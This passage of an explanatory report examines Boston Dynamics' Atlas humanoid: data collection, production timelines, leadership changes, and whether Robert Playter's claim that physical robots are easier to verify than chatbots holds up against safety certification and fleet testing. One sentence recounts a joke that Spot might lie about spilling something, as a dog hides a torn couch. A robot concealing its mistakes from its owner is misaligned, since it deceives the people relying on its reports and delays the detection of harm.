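Some tasks are also hard to teleoperate. Scott Kuindersma, the head of robotics research, told CBS News that precise control of the grippers' force was still "an interesting challenge", and that better teleoperation systems would allow more dexterous work. Pushing a plug into a socket, for example, depends on force as well as position. If the operator can't control the force well, a robot trained on the recordings won't learn to control it well either. This is a bigger problem for assembly, which Playter wanted Atlas to take on after sequencing.

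The shortage of robot recordings is another obstacle, and Parada said DeepMind was looking for ways to let Atlas learn without seeing every object in advance.

Playter's answer was to build 200 to 300 Atlas robots and use them to gather data at Hyundai's factories, DeepMind and Boston Dynamics. If 250 robots each recorded six hours a day, they would produce 1,500 hours of data daily, nearly as much as the 1,700 hours on which the Toyota institute pretrained its 2025 model. But if people steered all the robots, this would take 250 operators.

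Former employees said Boston Dynamics was making roughly four Atlas robots a month (Jones, 2026, *C-suite exodus at Boston Dynamics*). At that rate, making 200 would take more than four years. The company replied that it was switching from the prototype to the production version and quickly scaling up.

The Hyundai training centre that Playter was counting on began pilot operations in Georgia in June 2026 and full operation on 22 September, according to Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*. Atlas is learning there to sort parts into assembly order. Trainers steer the robots by teleoperation, according to ifeng's October 2026 report on Hyundai's plan for 25,000 Atlas robots. Data collection has therefore begun, but neither article gives the number of robots taking part.

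### Hype, and the dates

"There is definitely a hype cycle right now," Playter told CBS News in January. He said software could advance quickly, but reliable and affordable machines take time to build. The company's production rate of four robots a month supports his point. Rodriguez, however, told Koetsier that Atlas could do much more than engineers had yet got it to do, and that AI and control were "still one of the main bottlenecks". Both can be true, since hardware limits how many robots the company can make and software limits what each one can do.

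On stage at CES that month, Atlas got up from the floor, walked around and waved for several minutes, apparently without a mistake. WBUR's *Hyundai and Boston Dynamics unveil humanoid robot Atlas at CES* (2026) reported that an engineer was piloting it from nearby, so the performance was evidence of good hardware and balance but not of autonomy. There was better evidence of autonomy elsewhere. Boston Dynamics had recently completed a proof of concept on parts sequencing for Hyundai, according to Crowe, and some of the demonstrations at its CES booth were autonomous.

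Playter's dates have held up fairly well on paper, as the later statements show:

| Milestone | Playter, January 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory work | At Hyundai by 2028, starting with parts sequencing | Customer pilots in 2028 (Durbin, June); parts assembly by 2030 (Lee, September) |
| Mass production | A factory able to make 10,000 to 30,000 a year by 2028; tens of thousands a year by 2030 | 30,000 a year from 2030 (Durbin, June) |
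| Homes | In five to ten years | Industrial work first (Durbin, June) |

The timeline for mass production is the least settled of these. Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026) reported the plan from CES. Early in the television interview, Playter also spoke of building tens of thousands by 2028, but he later gave 2028 for the factory's capacity and 2030 for output on that scale. In May, investors were still hearing 30,000 by 2028, according to Pearl's *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout, an Ex-Amazon AI Chief Will Now …* (2026). A month later Durbin said 2030, which is two years later than the January headline but consistent with Playter's more careful answer.

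Durbin was confident about 2028. She said Atlas could start a pilot straight away, but the company wanted to begin with hard jobs that customers struggle to fill, and to give those customers a return on their money. Playter was firm that robots should work in factories before homes, partly for safety. He told Crowe that he couldn't wait for a robot to help him out of bed "20 years from now". That is later than his estimate of five to ten years, but lifting a person is probably among the last things a home robot will do.

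Playter left the company less than eight weeks after CES. Wessling reported that, according to Boston Dynamics, he planned to retire. Former employees told Jones that the board had pushed out departing executives because the company's lead over its rivals was shrinking, and that it was under pressure to deliver working humanoids to Hyundai sooner. Estrada (2026) reports in *How Boston Dynamics is turning robots into a real business* that Amanda McMaster, the interim chief, reorganised the whole company about two weeks into the job. By October she could cite Hyundai's commitment to deploy about 50,000 robots at its own and Kia's sites, although Estrada does not say how many of those would be Atlas.

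Rohit Prasad came from Amazon, where he was head scientist for Alexa and artificial general intelligence. Pearl pointed out that his background is mainly in AI, not robotics. His appointment suggests that the board agreed with Playter about what was missing, even if it wanted someone else to provide it.

The newest plan under Prasad takes Atlas outside carmaking for the first time. The Korea Daily reported that on 17 November 2026 the company announced it would test the robot at GlobalFoundries from early 2027. This roughly keeps the January promise to add customers that year. But the tests are meant to find out which jobs Atlas could do in a chip plant and to begin training it for them. So they fall short of what Durbin calls a pilot, in which the robot does work the customer needs done.

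## Why did Playter worry less about AI in robots than about chatbots, and does his argument hold?

Playter explained his view of AI's risks on the Lex Fridman Podcast in April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Fridman had asked him about large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Playter was surprised at how far they had come and "a little bit nervous" about them, largely because they could make disinformation worse. But he thought those risks had little to do with how his company would use such models in its robots. His reasoning went roughly like this:

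1. A working robot has a physical task, such as moving a box.
2. A person can easily see whether the robot has done the task, and done it correctly.
3. Someone who asks a chatbot a theoretical question may have no known truth to compare the answer with.
4. People can therefore catch a robot's mistakes more easily, so learning algorithms in robots are less worrying than language models.

The neatest phrase in the exchange, "physical reality is a good verifier", was probably Fridman's, since the reply was "That's exactly it."

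Playter also argued from history. "Humanity has figured out how to make machines safe," he said, through regulation and certification. In his view, nobody has that experience with software "that can be propagated worldwide in an instant", so people still have to work out the protocols for it. He didn't want that work to delay robots, saying "I think we can judge when a robot's being safe."

Playter also argued that robots spread slowly. In *Written Statement of Robert Playter* (2023), which he gave to a US Senate forum on AI risk that December, he said manufacturers have to build each robot reliably and affordably, which "probably buys us many years" before robots are common. Humanoids have since multiplied quickly from a small base. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts shipments at about 2,500 in 2024 and a projected 82,000 in 2026.

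Only the hardware is slow. If a whole fleet of Atlas robots can receive a new skill at once, it can receive a flaw in the learned policy just as fast, so a large fleet would have some of the problem Playter saw in software.

### What he made of language models

Playter admitted he didn't know much about how language models work. He believed they did "a kind of statistical averaging of the most common responses", which made them a "very elaborate word completion". He doubted this had anything to do with consciousness.

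Playter worried more about chatbots because of the difficulty of separating true statements from false ones. A statement can be true even if it appears on the web only once, he said. Averaging a true statement with a false one doesn't produce something moderately true, so somebody has to label which is which. Fridman replied that true statements may well be common online, and that the models were good at setting out the competing explanations on disputed questions.

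"Word completion" fairly describes the start of a language model's training, when the network learns to predict the next word. "Averaging" is misleading, because the prediction depends on all the preceding text, and an answer that is rare overall can be the most likely one in the right context. His doubt about consciousness may be correct, but it doesn't follow from the way the models learn. Natural selection favoured brains that helped animals survive and reproduce, and some of those brains became conscious anyway.

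Playter also said that people attribute emotion and intelligence to legged robots because the robots' gestures resemble an animal's. He wasn't convinced that machines would ever be sentient, though he thought they might simulate sentience, and he left open whether a machine could make someone feel they had a real friend.

Playter blamed a century of fiction for much of the fear of robots, and expected today's manual workers to end up operating the machines. According to Boston Dynamics, he dismissed the idea of robots taking over the world as a fantasy fed by fear on the podcast POLITICO Tech. He may well be right about that, but ordinary accidents are a harder test of his argument, because a robot can hurt someone just by making a mistake near them.

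### From a talking Spot to a robot inspector

During the week of the Fridman interview, Playter had seen a demonstration by Levatas, a partner that wrote gauge-reading software for Spot. Levatas had connected a language model to the robot so that people could command it by voice. This is an easy case for Playter's argument, because if Spot walks to the wrong room, whoever gave the order will probably notice.

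He was enthusiastic about such uses in strategy+business' *Boston Dynamics wants to change the world with its state-of-the-art robots*, an interview from around the same period. When the interviewer asked how he would deal with concerns about truthfulness and safety, he spoke of "creating boundaries to mitigate any risk". The boundaries he named were the company's ethical principles and its terms of sale, which forbid customers from arming the robots or using them to harm or intimidate. Those rules address deliberate misuse by customers but not a model's mistakes.

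By December 2025 Boston Dynamics was selling AI Visual Inspections, a subscription in which a vision-language model analyses images from Spot. The model's output is a statement about the world, the kind Playter had said was hard to check. The company's *Spot® Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025) tells buyers that the output may not always be accurate and that they should verify it independently before basing decisions on it.

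Physical reality is a good check on the model only where someone looks at the equipment, and the customer bought the robot to avoid sending someone to look. Suppose Spot inspects 1,000 pieces of equipment, of which 20 are faulty. The model catches 18 of the faults and raises 10 false alarms. If workers check all 28 alarms, they find the 18 faults and dismiss the rest. The two missed faults are among the 972 apparently normal results, and workers won't find them unless they check those too.

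### What a successful task can hide

Playter's argument is strong for the first job he wanted Atlas to do. When a robot puts car parts in order, a camera or a worker can check whether the right part is in the right slot, and a mistake can usually be corrected before it matters. Results that are easy to check also make robots easier to train and test. Toyota Research Institute could compare its policies over thousands of trials because it could tell whether each one had succeeded, for example by checking whether a kiwi was in the middle of the table.

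The check covers only the result, though. A robot may swing an arm past someone's head before putting the part in its slot, or crack a plastic clip that fails a year later. An observer who records only whether the part reached its slot will count both as successes.

Rare failures are also hard to catch by watching a robot. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. Most may be trivial, but a few may not be. Playter's check mostly measures average performance, but a machine can be "clever on average" without being "safe in the worst case", as Daniele Pucci, who runs the humanoid maker Generative Bionics, says in Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026).

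People may also notice a robot's misbehavior too late to prevent harm. Fridman joked that Spot might lie about having spilled something, as a dog would about a torn couch, but that its owner would "figure it out eventually", at least if it happened several times. Finding out eventually is good enough for a torn couch, but even one injury is too many, and knowing that the robot caused it doesn't undo it.

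So it is more useful to distinguish between tasks than between robots and chatbots. A programmer can run code written by a chatbot against a set of tests, which is quicker than checking most physical work. Helping a frail person out of bed is a physical task, but a good result is hard to define and a mistake may do permanent harm.

The two technologies are also less separate than they were. In his Senate statement, Playter distinguished several kinds of "Narrow AI", such as vision, language and motion control, and asked lawmakers not to regulate them "as one monolithic thing". That was a reasonable description of his products in 2023. The vision-language-action models that Boston Dynamics now wants for Atlas combine all three in one system, so an error in interpreting an instruction can cause a wrong movement. This seems to have happened when Toyota Research Institute's pretrained model did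 the wrong task.

Google DeepMind addressed a related problem in its first Gemini Robotics paper, from March 2025, which introduced ASIMOV, a collection of questions about whether an action or situation is dangerous. Some of the questions are drawn from hospital records of real injuries. They can test whether a model recognises a hazard, but not whether a robot will keep its elbow away from the person beside it. For that, DeepMind's approach relies on conventional low-level controllers that avoid collisions and limit force.

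### Certifying a machine that has to balance

Playter was right that engineers know how to make most industrial machines safe. They put a fence around an ordinary robot arm and fit the gate with a switch that cuts the arm's power when someone opens it. An inspector can test the switch without understanding the arm's program.

A learned policy is harder to inspect than a fixed program. An engineer can read the rule in a program that makes a robot slow down near a person. The 450-million-parameter network that controlled Atlas in 2025 has no such rule to read, and tests cover only the situations someone thought to try. But if a separate monitor can always stop the robot in time, an inspector may not need to understand the network.

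For example, suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres a second while the robot walks towards them at 1 metre a second. The monitor takes 0.2 seconds to react, and the robot takes another 0.8 seconds to stop, covering 0.4 metres as it slows. Over that second, the person covers 1.6 metres and the robot 0.6, so the monitor must start reacting while they are at least 2.2 metres apart. This calculation doesn't depend on how the network chooses the robot's movements.

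The argument assumes that a stopped robot is harmless. If cutting the power makes a robot 1.9 metres tall topple towards the person, the safe distance grows to about 4.1 metres. The robot could instead stay powered and hold its balance or sit down, but its balance controller would then be part of the safety system. If that controller is a learned policy, the inspector must again assess the network.

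Playter saw this difficulty too. In the Senate statement he asked whether disabling a robot on a staircase makes it more dangerous, since it could fall on someone below. He also asked who should be allowed to press the emergency stop in a public place, and how to keep it from "bad actors". He wrote that some basic assumptions borrowed from older industrial robots "must be revisited". Eight months earlier he had said that humanity had figured out how to make machines safe. The later position is better, and it removes much of the support that certification gave his original argument.

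IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional association, found that most existing robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stands stably without active control. ISO, the international standards organisation, is drafting safety requirements for industrial mobile robots that could become unstable without power. The document, ISO/CD 25785-1, was a committee draft in June 2026, so its contents could still change. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That points to completion in mid-2028, the year Playter expected Atlas to start work at Hyundai.

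The ISO draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. A planned second part will cover fitting the robots into particular applications. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls, so it may not apply to Atlas while a trainer is steering it.

Jin (2026), in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*, reported another new international standard, for testing walking robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles. It appears to cover performance, which affects safety but isn't the same thing. Research also has gaps. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, with less work on cybersecurity and standards.

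For now, some of the responsibility for safety falls on customers. European and British buyers of Spot's arm agree to carry out a conformity assessment for their own intended uses before putting it into service. All buyers acknowledge that Spot balances dynamically, may occasionally fall, and is not defective when conditions around it cause the fall. Those who license the interface for reinforcement learning research, which lets them program individual joints, accept that Spot may then "behave in unexpected ways" that don't match its documentation. Lawyers write such terms to limit liability, so they are poor evidence of how often anything goes wrong. They do show that Boston Dynamics won't promise that a customer's new policy will behave like the one the company tested.

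### Staged deployment and testing on fleets

The best reply on Playter's behalf is that he wanted robots to go first into industry, then into services and only later into homes, and in November 2025 he made safety one of his four conditions for them. This order makes sense because a factory can train its workers, mark out walkways and keep children away, so early failures happen where people are best prepared for them. Spot's terms likewise rule out general use in homes or near children.

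Playter also had a method for finding failures that demonstrations don't reveal. He told strategy+business that the company ran a fleet of Spots around the clock, and that together they walked about 1,000 miles and logged about 1,500 hours a week. Some faults, he said, appear only after thousands of hours. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours would turn up in this fleet about every seven weeks. With 1,000 robots at customers' sites, each running 10 hours a week, it would turn up about once a week, so the company gains a lot by finding it first. After trials of Stretch with customers such as DHL and Maersk, the company also told them what had failed and how it planned to fix it.

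Playter also argued in the Senate statement that a robot that understands its surroundings better will be safer around people. His example was training pictures with blurred faces, which protect privacy but may make a robot worse at detecting the unblurred people it meets. He is right that learning can make robots safer, and this is a good answer to anyone who treats AI only as a new source of danger.

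Ten million safe hours among trained adults in factories are weak evidence that a robot will be safe in a home, where a toddler might grab its leg. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), Erikk Cass of iMerit describes homes full of children, pets, clutter and half-hidden objects. He estimates that humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in the systems that collect failures and learn from them. His company sells data services for AI, so he has an interest in saying this, but his point about homes is hard to dispute.

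Frequent retraining is a problem even inside the factory. "As the product changes, your reliability work has to be redone," Playter said of Spot, and his target of a day or two per task leaves Atlas little time for that. In two days, a fleet like Spot's would log about 430 hours and have roughly a 4% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours. Boston Dynamics could reduce the problem by retraining the learned policies without changing the underlying software that protects people, so that earlier safety tests would still count. This would suit tasks in which Atlas's motion controller sits beneath the learned policy, but would work less well for tasks like lifting the fridge, where the policy also has to keep the robot balanced.
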